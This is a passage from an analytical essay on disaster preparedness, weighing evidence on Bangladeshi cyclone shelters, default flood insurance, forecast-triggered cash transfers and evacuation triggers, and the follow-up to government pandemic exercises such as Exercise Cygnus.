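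UNDRR reports that Bangladesh's preparedness programme has been credited with reducing cyclone deaths from half a million in 1970 to 26 in 2020. But the cyclones of 1970, 1991 and 2007 were all Category 4 storms, and none that strong has hit the country since, according to Alam. Cyclone Bulbul's winds, for example, reached only 120 km/h.

The fairest comparison is between the cyclones of 1991 and 2007. Deaths fell at least 16-fold, while the share of households that stayed at home fell only from about 69% to between 59% and 67%. With nothing else changed, fewer people staying at home would have reduced deaths by 16% at most. These figures are rough and come from different surveys, but survey error is far too small to explain the gap. Paul (2009), in *Why relatively fewer people died*, points to the duration of the storm and surge, the time and place of Sidr's landfall, the coastal vegetation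 and the embankments. Sidr landed beside the Sundarbans, the world's largest mangrove forest, and destroyed nearly a third of it.

Homes also became stronger. The share of Alam's interviewees living in single-storey brick or partly brick houses had risen from 3% to 17%. *Factors of cyclone disaster deaths in coastal Bangladesh* describes similar improvements in houses and informal shelters, alongside better warnings. Rising incomes probably paid for some of these improvements, so deaths would have fallen somewhat even without a shelter programme.

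There is much better evidence that shelters protect the people who reach them. Everyone in Bern's survey who reached a brick or concrete building survived. *Cyclone Deaths in Bangladesh, May 1985* (1986) compares two islands that the same cyclone hit. The families studied on Urir Char, which had no shelters, lost 40% of their members, while those studied on Sandwip, which had at least eight shelters, lost 3.4%. The surge may have hit one island harder, but some of the difference is probably due to the shelters.

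Chowdhury and colleagues estimated that deaths in the areas they studied in 1991 would have been a fifth higher without purpose-built shelters, so the shelters prevented about one death in six. There were too few shelters to prevent more, and about 75,000 people in 11 localities took refuge in other buildings, such as schools, offices and private houses. Overcrowding in the purpose-built shelters killed eight people that night, five of them children.

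Haque and colleagues write that nobody has established the precise effect of shelters, embankments or awareness programmes, but that these measures appear to have saved millions of lives. "Millions" seems too high, since it would take several more storms as deadly as the one in 1970 to kill that many. A similar fall in cyclone deaths in the neighbouring Indian state of Odisha suggests that preparation matters. The World Bank (2014) reports nearly 10,000 deaths there in a 1999 cyclone and far milder effects from a similarly intense one in 2013, but that comparison can't separate the effect of shelters from that of forecasts either.

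### Transport, registers and animals

People who can't walk to a shelter need someone to take them. In Queensland, Australia, the authorities finished evacuating people, including hospital patients, more than four hours before Cyclone Yasi struck in 2011. Haque and colleagues report that nobody died as a direct result of the cyclone. There is no comparison group, and a rich country with solid houses might have lost few people anyway. Hospitals are also the easiest case, because staff know where every patient is and decide for them.

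Village volunteers could use a register of residents who are disabled, frail or heavily pregnant to find those who need help, but they also need enough time and people to move them. Suppose 40 residents need carrying, and a team of 15 volunteers forms seven pairs. If each round trip takes half an hour, the team can move 14 people an hour and needs almost three hours to move everyone. With an hour's notice, 26 people would still be at home. A van or an earlier start would make the register much more useful.

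Buses help a family that has no car, but not one that is staying with its cattle or guarding its house. Before sending buses, an agency could ask a sample of households what would stop them from leaving, and spend the money on animal pens or police patrols if livestock or theft were common answers. In May 2024, officials in one Bangladeshi district mobilised about 6,000 volunteers to help people reach shelters before Cyclone Remal, according to India Today NE's *Cyclone 'Remal' batters coasts of Bangladesh and West Bengal amid heavy rains*. Nobody reported how many residents would have gone to a shelter without their help.

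Pet-friendly shelters in richer countries follow the same reasoning as the combined shelters and *killas*. Paul notes that owning a pet influences whether Americans comply with evacuation orders. This is a good reason to admit pets, but it doesn't show how many more people would come. A county could find out by opening pet-friendly shelters in some districts before others and counting arrivals. Aid sent in response to a forecast can also protect animals. Anticipation Hub's *What the evidence says* reports that 29% of the households that received such aid in Bangladesh lost an animal, compared with 63% of others, though there was no significant difference for cattle.

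### Insurance that people have to decline

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Emergency alerts on American phones are on by default, so they reach people who would never have signed up for them, but those people still have to act on the alert. Insurance is a better test of what defaults can achieve, because a default can insure people without any action on their part.

The best evidence comes from real purchases. From June 2019 to February 2020, an American insurer offered its flood insurance applicants an extra $35-a-year policy called FloodReady. It pays up to $10,000 towards rebuilding with flood-resistant materials after a flood. Some applicants had to add it, while others got it unless they removed it. Conell-Price (2021), in *Encouraging Resiliency With Auto-Enrollment in Supplemental Flood Insurance Coverage*, estimates that including it by default raised the share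 who bought it from 12% to 35%. The insurer assigned applicants by region and date, not at random, but applicants in the two regions had bought the cover at similar rates beforehand.

These applicants were already buying flood insurance, so they accepted that they were at risk. The increase of 23 percentage points was far larger than the one to four points from planning prompts in the larger vaccination and colonoscopy trials. Some of the extra buyers may not have noticed the charge. Renewal rates after a clear reminder would show how many wanted the cover.

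Defaults work less well on people who have already made up their minds. In *Default options and insurance demand*, Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2023) offered 1,187 homeowners a choice of flood cover in a survey. Including the cover by default raised the share who chose it by 17 to 18 percentage points in the Netherlands, where few people have flood insurance. It had no overall effect in the United Kingdom, where most people do, though it did influence homeowners there who reported no experience of floods or flood insurance. About a third of the Dutch effect came about because people who had to give up the cover thought more about how they would regret doing so after a flood, and less about the price.

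Wharton's *Choice Architecture and Insurance* describes a similar experiment on earthquake cover, in which homeowners were more than 1.6 times as likely to buy the cover when it was included unless they declined it. People can also stick with a default that doesn't suit them. *Deductible Choice in Flood Insurance* analysed 252,280 American policies and found that most owners kept the default deductible, the amount they must pay themselves before the insurer pays anything. Some would probably have been better off with a different deductible.

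### Protection that needs no decision

Some measures go further than defaults and remove the choice. British mortgage lenders require flood cover, and insurers include it in standard home policies. As a result, about 95% of British homeowners have it, although only 39% of those in Robinson and colleagues' survey said they did. These measures insure many people who don't know they are covered, which an information campaign could not be expected to do.

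Automatic devices do the same for actions that people would have to take within seconds. A gas meter with a motion sensor can close its valve when the ground shakes, and a railway can connect earthquake alerts to its trains' brakes, so that a train starts to slow before the driver has understood the message. Automation suits actions that are simple, urgent and easy to reverse. A false alarm, for example, makes a train only a few minutes late. Evacuation does not meet these conditions, and a device cannot carry it out for a family.

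A strong house comes closest to a default setting, because its owners decide once, years before the storm, and can then stay at home in reasonable safety. The richest households in Paul's survey had the lowest evacuation rate (14%), and many took in neighbours. Alam proposes raised houses that would normally hold a family of seven and could shelter 40 people in an emergency. A grant for one such house would protect more than 30 neighbours and shorten their walk to shelter.

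Most households on that coast could not pay for one themselves. Their average income was about 13,000 taka a month, or roughly $120. Conell-Price reports that in the United States, even modest flood-proofing costs more than $9,000 for an average home, and 47% of households would struggle to meet an unexpected $400 expense. A grant for a third of the cost would still leave such a household with more than $6,000 to pay.

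Even people who can afford protection may not buy it when the price is lowered. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (Wagner, 2021) found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk American flood zones bought flood insurance, even though premiums were two-thirds of the cost of insuring them. People may respond differently to a grant for building work, which lasts for decades. Still, a government would do well to combine a large grant with a builder who handles the paperwork, and to offer both after a flood, when the walls are already open.

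### Dependence and wasted help

One objection to these measures is that people who receive help stop protecting themselves. Some evidence supports this, since 10% of those who stayed at home during Cyclone Sidr had trusted embankments to protect them. Several embankments later collapsed during Cyclone Remal. People who rely on protection that fails can end up worse off than if they had never had it, so officials should tell residents how large a surge an embankment can withstand and when to leave anyway.

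Shelters show less sign of this problem. Residents of Patenga told Alam that poor families went to shelters partly because they hoped for food and other assistance. If so, the prospect of food helped draw people out of the weakest houses before a storm, which is the programme's purpose. People also kept improving their homes as more shelters were built, though they might have improved them faster without the shelters.

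Another objection, partly true of every measure here, is that the help goes to people who would have acted anyway. Of every 35 people who bought FloodReady when the insurer included it, about 12 would have bought it regardless. They paid their own premiums, so the insurer lost nothing on them. With a grant, the government pays for such people. If 300 households each take $3,000 to strengthen their homes, and 100 of them would have done the work anyway, the government spends $900,000 to strengthen 200 more homes. That is $4,500 per additional home, which may still be worth paying.

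Estimates for shelters need the same correction. Chowdhury and colleagues estimated that a shelter could prevent deaths for about $80 each. They based this on a building for 2,000 people that cost 2.5 million taka, in a place where 413 of every 1,000 people without shelter died. If full, it would save about 826 lives at roughly 3,000 taka each. This assumes that nobody inside would have found another safe building. If half would have, the cost doubles to $160 per life, which is still very cheap.

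The more serious problem with crowded shelters is unequal access. Participants told Alam that people living nearby tended to fill the space, leaving little for those who had walked farther. In Maheskhali, 10 of 33 respondents had to go home because the shelter was full. Volunteers could reserve floor space for outlying hamlets and tell nearby families with brick houses to stay home.

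## Money and evacuation orders released at a trigger agreed in advance

Volunteers, vans and grants can only help if someone sends them before the hazard arrives. Officials, like households, may believe a forecast and still put off acting on it while they wait for a firmer one, consult another department, or look for money that nobody has set aside. Agreeing on a trigger point settles these questions in advance. A trigger point is an observable condition at which a stated action begins, and it works for an institution roughly as an if-then plan does for a person.

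### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger consists of a measured indicator, a threshold on that indicator, an action, and a person or fund required to carry it out. The table compares a real trigger for flood payments, described by Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) in *The Importance of Being Early?*, with an invented one for a wildfire.

| Part | Flood payments, Bangladesh, 2020 | Wildfire evacuation, invented |
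|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Water level at one river gauge, forecast five days ahead | Position of the fire front |
| Threshold | 20.35 metres | A road 6 km from the town |
| Action | Send 4,500 taka to each listed household by mobile money | Order everyone north of Bridge Street to leave |
| Bound to act | World Food Programme (WFP), with money from a UN emergency fund | County sheriff |

Aid agencies use the term anticipatory action for aid or protection delivered on a forecast, before a disaster, under rules agreed in advance. A plan to "release aid if flooding becomes severe" is as vague as a family's plan to leave "if the fire gets close". If a plan doesn't say who acts, it can fail even when everyone agrees that the river has passed the trigger level, because each agency may expect another to act first. For payments, the money also has to be set aside in advance.

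### Where to draw the line for a wildfire

Incident commanders, who run the response to a fire, usually choose a ridge, river or road as their trigger point, because they can easily tell when the fire has crossed it. In 2005 Thomas Cova and colleagues proposed a way to calculate where the line should be, using digital maps and a model of how fire spreads. The basic sum is simple:

> distance of the line = speed of the fire × time people need to leave

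If a fire travels at 2 km/h and evacuating a town takes 3 hours, the trigger line is 6 km from the town. A fire that crosses the line at noon reaches the town at 3 p.m., just as the evacuation finishes.

The three hours have to cover everything between the crossing and that last car, including the time to issue the order and the time families spend checking with neighbours and packing. If the three-hour estimate covers only driving, and households take another hour to set off, the line should be at 8 km.

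Fires move faster uphill and with the wind, so the line is usually an uneven ring around the town, farther out in the directions from which a fire would arrive soonest. In modelling of the border region near San Diego, a person on foot in the worst location might need to be warned when the fire was 2 km away in extreme south-westerly winds and 6 km away in extreme north-easterly ones. Later researchers replaced the expert's guess at evacuation time with a traffic simulation. These methods improve the position of the line, but a simulation can't show whether residents will leave when ordered to.

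### When acting on an uncertain forecast pays

A flood forecast may be wrong, so an agency has to decide how likely a flood must be before it spends money. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would prevent, and p the probability of the flood. An agency that does nothing loses p × L on average. An agency that acts spends C whether or not the flood comes. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

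> C < p × L, which is the same as p > C/L

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio. If acting costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100, the ratio is 20%, and the agency should act whenever the forecast probability is above 20%. If it acts on ten forecasts of 30% and three floods occur, it spends 200 and prevents losses of 300. The programme saves a net 100, even though seven of the ten activations are false alarms.

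Few measures prevent the whole loss. If acting prevents only a share r of it, the rule becomes p > C/(r × L). If r is one half, the threshold doubles to 40%. The same ten activations cost 200 but prevent only 150, so the agency should have waited for a forecast probability above 40%.

Cash has an advantage over sandbags or buses because a false alarm doesn't waste all of it. As Pople and colleagues point out, the money still goes to poor households. If each payment of 20 is worth 10 to a family that is never flooded, the seven false alarms provide 70 in benefits, and the ten activations produce a net gain of 20 instead of a net loss of 50. With evacuation, a false alarm may do further harm by adding to warning fatigue, and a planner should include that in C even though it is hard to price.

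The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. If floods follow only 15% of the forecasts that give a 30% chance, ten activations cost 200 but prevent only 150 in losses on average, even when acting prevents the entire loss. An agency can check the accuracy of its probabilities by comparing past forecasts with how often floods followed.

Different actions can have different thresholds. In 2020 the WFP began preparing when forecasts made ten days ahead put the chance of an extreme flood above 50%, and paid households only after a further trigger with a five-day lead. This split makes sense because preparation mostly meant phoning people to check their details. By the cost-loss rule, such cheap work could probably have started on a forecast well below 50%.

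### Cash before the flood in Bangladesh

During the 2017 floods in Bangladesh, a small Red Cross and Red Crescent project gave 5,000 taka (about $60) to each of 1,039 poor households in the Brahmaputra basin before an early flood peak. The project released the money when a forecast reached a level set in advance. *Household-level effects of providing forecast-based cash in anticipation of extreme weather events* (Gros, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) compares recipients with similar households that received nothing, and reports that the cash reduced stress, anxiety and the risk of debt. Pople and colleagues criticise the study for its small sample and poorly matched comparison group, so these effects are uncertain.

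The WFP's programme in July 2020 was much larger. Forecasts met the preparation trigger on 4 July and the payment trigger on 11 July. The agency then sent 23,434 households along the Jamuna River 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' food spending. More than half got it on 14 July, and on average the money arrived a week before the water peaked in the recipient's village.

These payments were not randomized. The WFP had time to contract only one mobile-money company, bKash, so it left out households on the same lists whose bKash accounts were missing, blocked or dormant. Pople and colleagues used these households as a comparison group and surveyed 9,038 households by telephone 10 to 12 weeks later.

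| Outcome | Without cash | Change with cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare | 53% | +5.7 points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +3.9 points |
| Lost sheep, goats or pigs | 31% | −2.7 points |
| Borrowed money | 70% | −2.5 points (not significant at the 0.05 level) |
| Children ate three meals the day before | 80% | +4 points |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | −18 points |

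The last row comes from a smaller survey five months after the payment, so people were recalling the worst days of the flood from months earlier. By then, children in the two groups were eating equally often, but adults in households that had received cash were still eating better.

The rise in preparation is the result most relevant to the gap between warning and action. About 60% of the comparison group said they had received an early warning, and nearly half had done nothing to prepare. Cash may have let families hire a boat or buy food, but people can also take an unexpected payment from the United Nations as a sign that something is coming, and the two effects cannot be separated in this study. More than four in ten households that received the cash still took no action.

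People who keep an account in working order may also be better organised than people who don't. Recipients had slightly more schooling. Among households where the respondent had no schooling, the benefits for food and life satisfaction were similar, but the effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample was half the size.

Some findings also changed between versions of the study, which is another reason for caution. In Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, the cash significantly reduced costly borrowing but did not significantly increase the number of preparations. The 2026 version reports the opposite on both. The two versions describe somewhat different comparison groups, which may explain the change. Even so, modest effects that depend on the choice of comparison group are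 a poor basis for confident claims about debt or preparation.

### Early payment compared with later payment

Researchers have run randomised trials to test whether early money does more good than the same amount given later. This is a harder test of anticipatory action than comparing families with and without cash, since those with cash will usually eat better.

*Anticipatory cash transfer for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) compared 725 households in north-eastern Nigeria that received a lump sum when climate data crossed a threshold with 725 that received the same amount after the flood. The households paid early took more steps to protect themselves before the flood. Short-term spending, on food or anything else, did not differ significantly between the groups.

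The timing of the late payment makes the result on spending hard to interpret. According to the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, the late group got its money in early November 2022, about two months behind schedule, and interviewers returned in early to mid-December. The survey therefore compared families who had spent their grant months before with families who had received theirs about a month before. The early group might have eaten better during the flood, but nobody measured this at the time. The International Rescue Committee ran the programme, and its separate summary lists the gains in preparation, coping and investment but does not mention the lack of a difference in spending.

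*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by interviewing people before and after the late payment. The study randomised 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Households in Nepal received about $115, either within days of the 2022 flood or about six weeks after it. Households in Bangladesh received about $41, either just before the 2024 flood peaked or about a month after it. The table compares the early group with the late group in both countries combined.

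| Outcome | Before the late payment | A few weeks after the late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Food consumption score | 2.4% higher | No significant difference |
| Skipping meals and similar economies | 6.8% lower | No significant difference |
| Anxiety and depression | 0.10 standard deviations lower | No significant difference |
| Life satisfaction | 0.18 standard deviations higher | No significant difference |

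In the final survey the groups were again similar, apart from a 4% difference in economising on food in Bangladesh. Christian and colleagues conclude that early payment is a pure gain, because the early group did better at first and no worse afterwards. That is a fair reading, and weeks of hunger during a flood matter even if their effects are gone by spring. But the gain lasted only a month or two, and the trial gives little reason to think that early cash makes families permanently better off or protects their assets.

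It also leaves out the cost of false alarms. The researchers chose all the recipients before the flood, and every village in the analysis was in an area that flooded. A real programme that pays early will sometimes pay for floods that never arrive, which a programme that pays late can avoid by waiting to see whether the flood comes.

Suppose a payment of 20 prevents a loss of 60 if it arrives before a flood and 50 if it arrives afterwards. If the forecast probability of a flood is p, early payment gains 60p − 20 on average. Late payment gains 30p, because it costs nothing when there is no flood. Early payment is therefore better than late payment only if p exceeds two-thirds, whereas it is better than no payment if p exceeds one-third. The two-thirds threshold falls if money sent in a false alarm still does some good, and rises if late payment works nearly as well as early payment. River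 floods in Bangladesh are a favourable case because forecasters there predict them very accurately. The threshold would be harder to meet for flash floods or tornadoes.

### When the threshold is reached and the money is late

The Nepal programme is also an example of a trigger that released money too late for people to use it before a flood, for example to move livestock. Forecasts for the Karnali river met the threshold on 8 October 2022. The river peaked the next day, and the first payments went out on 11 October. Over 90% of the early group had their money within two weeks of the peak, which is still far sooner than in an ordinary relief operation.

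The trigger gave one day's notice for an action that took at least three. There is no evidence in the trial's account that officials doubted the forecast or hesitated to pay. Planners have to measure how long the whole payment process takes and then choose an indicator that gives at least that much warning, just as a fire service has to know how long it takes to evacuate a town.

In the 2020 programme in Bangladesh, the WFP sent its last batch of payments on 30 July, 19 days after the trigger, because it needed more time to complete its calls and check accounts. The most common date for flooding to peak in a village was 22 July. Yet households in this batch reported no greater loss of assets than those paid on 14 July. If the cash protected assets because it came before the flood, the households paid late should have lost more. The comparison can't rule out a modest difference, but it weakens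 the case that the exact date mattered.

Releasing money at an agency's discretion, instead of at an agreed trigger, causes longer delays. During the 2019 floods in Bangladesh, which had no agreed trigger, the UN fund approved money for the WFP 35 days after the peak, which Pople and colleagues call very rapid. Households received cash about 100 days after the peak. The agency needed the roughly 65 days after the approval to find the affected families and arrange the payments, so an instant decision would have saved five weeks at most. Much of the speed in 2020 must have come from having lists, a payment plan and money ready.

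Doubt and fear of a false alarm probably make officials take longer to decide. An official who acts on 30% forecasts will be wrong seven times in ten, and the expense will be visible each time. If the official waits for confirmation, they can say that the evidence was not yet clear, and the families harmed by the delay may never know that help could have come sooner. When a rule has been agreed in advance, the official only has to defend following it. None of the flood programmes tested this explanation directly, since the 2019 and 2020 responses differed in many ways besides who made the decision.

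### Rule or judgment

A fixed trigger can't account for conditions it doesn't measure. The 2020 trigger in Bangladesh relied on a single gauge, but local floods peaked anywhere from mid-July to the beginning of August, and some villages flooded much worse than others. A fixed action can also miss people who need help. The WFP reached 38,000 households by telephone and paid 23,434 of them. Many of the rest were just as poor and just as badly flooded, but weren't paid because they had the wrong kind of account.

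A bigger danger is that a hazard unfolds in a way the trigger's designers did not expect. The World Bank's pandemic insurance fund, set up in 2017, would pay for an Ebola outbreak only after a certain number of deaths in a second country, because its designers expected a severe outbreak to spread between countries. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people but caused only a few deaths across the border, so the insurance paid nothing.

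Following the evacuation rule can be worse than doing nothing if a wildfire starts close to town. A fire that starts 2 km away is already inside the 6 km trigger line. At 2 km/h it arrives in an hour, so families who need three hours to leave could meet it on the road. The plan needs a different instruction for this case, such as sheltering in a solid building or on cleared ground, and someone with the authority to give it.

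People who live with the hazard may notice such gaps before an agency does. In *Behaviourally-Informed Early Warning and Anticipatory Action*, Ayers, Chadburn and Hoque argue that communities trust a warning system more when they help to set its triggers. Their main example is the Start Network, a group of aid organisations with funds arranged in advance. Much of their evidence comes from 14 interviews with people involved in the network, and Hoque works for one of its funds, so the claim needs independent testing. Even so, residents will often know if a road floods before the gauge reaches the trigger level, and asking them takes little effort.

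A sensible compromise is to make it easier for officials to act early than to hold back. They could act before the threshold whenever they saw good reason to. Once the threshold was reached, the money or the order would go out unless a named person stopped it within, say, an hour and wrote down why. After several seasons, the agency could use these records to count how often its officials had been right to hold back. A second trigger, based on the measured river level, could ensure that families still got paid if the forecast missed a flood.

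## What exercises and evidence briefings changed in governments

A trigger can release money that an agency has set aside, but it can't supply hospital beds, buses or draft laws that nobody has prepared. Governments run exercises to find such gaps. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a simulated emergency. In other exercises, staff treat volunteers who pose as patients. Several exercises have anticipated much of a later disaster, but the governments that ran them had not fixed most of the gaps by the time it happened.

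People in a household who believe a warning can usually decide to act on it. In a government, the official who writes up an exercise may have no authority over hospitals, the minister who has that authority may never read the report, and both may need money from a treasury that took no part in the exercise. A family that leaves a flood zone also benefits within hours, whereas a minister who pays for spare hospital capacity takes money from current patients and will probably have left the post before anyone needs the beds. By January 2020, the British prime minister, health secretary and Cabinet Office minister who had dealt with the country's last big pandemic exercise had all left those posts.

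### Hurricane Pam, July 2004

In July 2004, some 300 federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an imaginary Category 3 hurricane called Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise. In the scenario, water poured over the levees and flooded New Orleans. A million people fled, many others stayed, and more than 60,000 died.

The participants spent the week drafting plans for rescue, medical care and shelter, and left much of the transport planning for later workshops. FEMA postponed some of the follow-up work, and Senate investigators later heard that the agency could not find about $15,000 for travel. In April 2005, Louisiana made its transport department responsible for evacuation transport. The department's head, Johnny Bradberry, told the investigators that the department had made no plans to provide any.

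Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, 13 months after the exercise, and flooded the city while tens of thousands of people were still there. Rescuers and doctors used parts of the unfinished plan, including its staging areas, where evacuees got medical care before moving on. People with cars fared much better. The state opened inbound motorway lanes to outbound traffic, and more than a million people got away. Louisiana had rewritten that traffic plan after long jams during Hurricane Ivan in September 2004. The anger of thousands of drivers probably put more pressure on officials than a draft report did.

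### Exercise Cygnus, October 2016

The UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 could compel people to hand over documents and give sworn evidence, so it was able to follow one exercise's findings year by year. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) describes Exercise Cygnus as a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic in its seventh week. In the scenario, up to half the population would catch it, and 200,000 to 400,000 people would die. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, health services, prisons and local bodies.

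Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons and the overall finding that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals and social care had little room to expand, and social care would need support if hospitals moved patients there to free beds.

In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza, but nobody mentioned that overall finding. At the committee's request, officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health, which was due to finish by early 2018. The table shows what happened to several tasks. The last two come from Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016 about MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease.

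| Task | Who had it | State when Covid-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a pandemic influenza law | Readiness board | Done |
| Plan for excess deaths | Readiness board | Partly done |
| Plan extra capacity in health and social care | Readiness board | Unfinished |
| Consider asking non-essential workers to stay home | Ministers agreed to it, but the board's work plan omitted it | No plan for a lockdown |
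| Write a briefing on South Korea's response to MERS | Nobody | Not done |
| Compare quarantine with voluntary isolation | Nobody | Not done |

In June 2020, 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons were still unfinished. In Scotland, 8 of 22 were unfinished when the pandemic began, so follow-up was possible, though the two governments had different work to do.

Hallett concludes that the work would have been late even without Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The delay is usually blamed on Brexit because the government moved emergency planners to Yellowhammer from late 2018, and the readiness board did not meet for a year. But the board had already missed its first deadline by then. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, the Cabinet Office official in charge of emergency planning, had warned that the Department of Health had not committed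 enough resources to the programme. Two former ministers told Hallett that Yellowhammer even helped, because it brought in about 15,000 extra staff who could later work on the pandemic. Their view should be discounted somewhat because they had served in the government that moved the planners, but the preparations also increased stocks of critical medicines.

Participants in Exercise Alice asked for a briefing on how South Korea quarantined about 17,000 people in 2015. The health department was supposed to assign the exercise's 12 actions to people but never did. A shortage of money doesn't explain the lack of follow-up, since one official could have written the briefing in a few weeks. In September 2020, the department acknowledged that understanding the Asian response earlier might have helped it start building testing systems sooner.

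Few people outside central government could press for any of this, because they didn't know about it. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another body went to court, and first heard of Alice in 2022. Inside government, the existence of a board seems to have made people less worried. Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018, told the inquiry that he had found it reassuring.

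Even if Britain had completed all 22 lessons, it would still have lacked some of what it needed most. Because the Cygnus scenario began in week seven, nobody practised stopping the virus early, and no British exercise before 2020 covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Hallett believes the country would have been "far better prepared" had it acted on its past exercises. That seems right for care homes and protective equipment, but her judgement is made with hindsight and depends on counting Alice and the earlier exercises as well as Cygnus.

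### Crimson Contagion, 2019

Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises with federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus from China to Chicago, 110 million Americans fell ill, and 586,000 died. Participants disagreed about which federal department was in charge, lacked money for the response, and found that American factories could not make enough protective equipment.

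*The New York Times* published the department's October 2019 draft report in March 2020. The White House told the newspaper that it had responded to the exercise with an executive order on influenza vaccines. President Trump had signed such an order in September 2019, but better influenza vaccines did not help against a coronavirus.

The United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case in January 2020, five months after the main Crimson Contagion exercise. Nobody could have rebuilt an industry in that time, so the exercise is a poor test of whether the government would have followed up. But there was time to settle which department was in charge, and doing so would have cost very little. No inquiry appears to have traced who was responsible for each finding, the way Hallett did for Cygnus.

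### Exercise Pegasus, 2025

Exercise Pegasus, Britain's next large pandemic exercise, avoided some of the faults of Cygnus. It took place on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, according to a ministerial statement republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2025). The three days covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Participants therefore had to deal with the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped, and couldn't fall back on plans for influenza.

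Some of the problems had already come up in Solaris, a preparatory tabletop exercise. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that feedback from 17 local resilience forums (groups of local public services that plan for emergencies) included complaints of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources. The UK government (2026) says Pegasus then showed that decision-making roles and guidance needed to be clearer, especially for local bodies. The exercise also showed that departments needed an agreed way to share out protective equipment and early tests while both were scarce.

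These early findings went into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, less than five months after the last exercise day. Most of its actions have a named lead organisation, which the actions from Exercise Alice never had. A few have a firm deadline. The health department, for example, has until March 2027 to finish a draft law covering every kind of pandemic. Many others are due only "between now and 2030", and the next general election has to take place before then. The strategy comes with about £1 billion for health protection in the current spending period, but later funding depends on future spending reviews.

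The full findings are taking longer. Hallett had recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. When a parliamentarian asked about the three-month limit, the health minister, Dalton, replied that the report would follow a fourth phase, on recovery, which was still to come (*Infectious Diseases*, 2025). In January 2026 the government told the House of Lords that it planned to hold this phase in the summer and publish the report in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

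Waiting for the last phase is defensible if the phases bear on one another, but it means the report will appear more than a year after the October exercise. Until then, nobody outside government can check the lessons against the promises the way the inquiry did for Cygnus.

### Whether exercises improve the real response

Hospitals and health agencies run exercises far more often than national governments do, so there is more research on their exercises. In 2017 Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed published evaluations of health-emergency exercises. Participants generally reported that they knew more and felt more confident afterwards, and exercises often exposed faults in plans. Very few studies examined whether an organisation then did better in a real emergency.

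Evaluations typically end when the exercise does. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills on health* (Bajow, Alesa and colleagues, 2024) describes a drill at a Riyadh hospital in which 23 volunteers played the victims of a collapsed building. Emergency staff assessed 67% of the victims within five minutes. About 83% of those who gave feedback said that the cards describing each victim's injuries had helped them respond. The study did not compare these staff with others who hadn't drilled, and no later disaster tested them. Staff had also attended a briefing ten days before the drill, so it could not show how they would cope with a collapse that came without notice.

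Skryabina's group later came closer to a real test by studying health workers who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Those who had taken part in an exercise beforehand said they had felt better prepared. They were still reporting their confidence, though this time after a real emergency. Staff who volunteer for exercises may also be more experienced, a problem shared by surveys of tsunami drills.

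There is better evidence that governments learn from real outbreaks, though they can also draw the wrong lesson. After MERS in 2015, South Korea built isolation beds and a laboratory network that could expand testing quickly, and it used them in January 2020. In Britain, the 2009 influenza pandemic was mild, and most of the country's stockpiles went unused. Hallett thinks this gave governments a false sense of security. By the time of Cygnus, officials were relying on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting their plans.

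### Telling officials about research

Officials learn from an exercise what is wrong, but often not how to fix it. Two studies examined the easier case, in which officials learn of a cheap measure that works.

In an experiment, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a short session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. The researchers later asked municipal officials whether their municipalities were sending such letters. Informing mayors raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points, from about a third, so more than half of the informed municipalities still didn't send them.

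The 10-point gain is large for a single meeting, and it shows that some mayors had lacked the information. But a letter costs little, brings in revenue within the mayor's term and needs no other institution's consent. Preparing care homes for a pandemic has none of these advantages, so the same briefing would probably achieve less. Officials also reported the outcome themselves, and some may have wanted to please the researchers.

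Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos (2024) looked at American cities that already had evidence of their own. Thirty cities had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to letters, emails and other messages with a national nudge unit. The researchers went back to find out which changes the cities had kept using:

| How the city tested the change | Share of changes adopted |
|---|---|
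| In a message it already sent | 67% |
| In a new message | 12% |
| All trials | 27% |

Neither the strength of the evidence nor the city's main characteristics strongly predicted adoption. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the difference in adoption to organisational inertia. If a city tests new wording in its annual tax bill, staff have to send the bill again next year anyway, and the better wording is already in the file. A new postcard goes out again only if somebody decides to send it, finds the money for postage and takes on the extra work.

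Nobody randomly assigned the changes to existing or new messages, so cities may have used existing messages for the services they cared about most. Even so, the 55-point gap is wide enough to matter to anyone planning an exercise. A finding that changes a form, contract or training course already in use is much more likely to be adopted than one that needs a new programme.

### What got findings carried out

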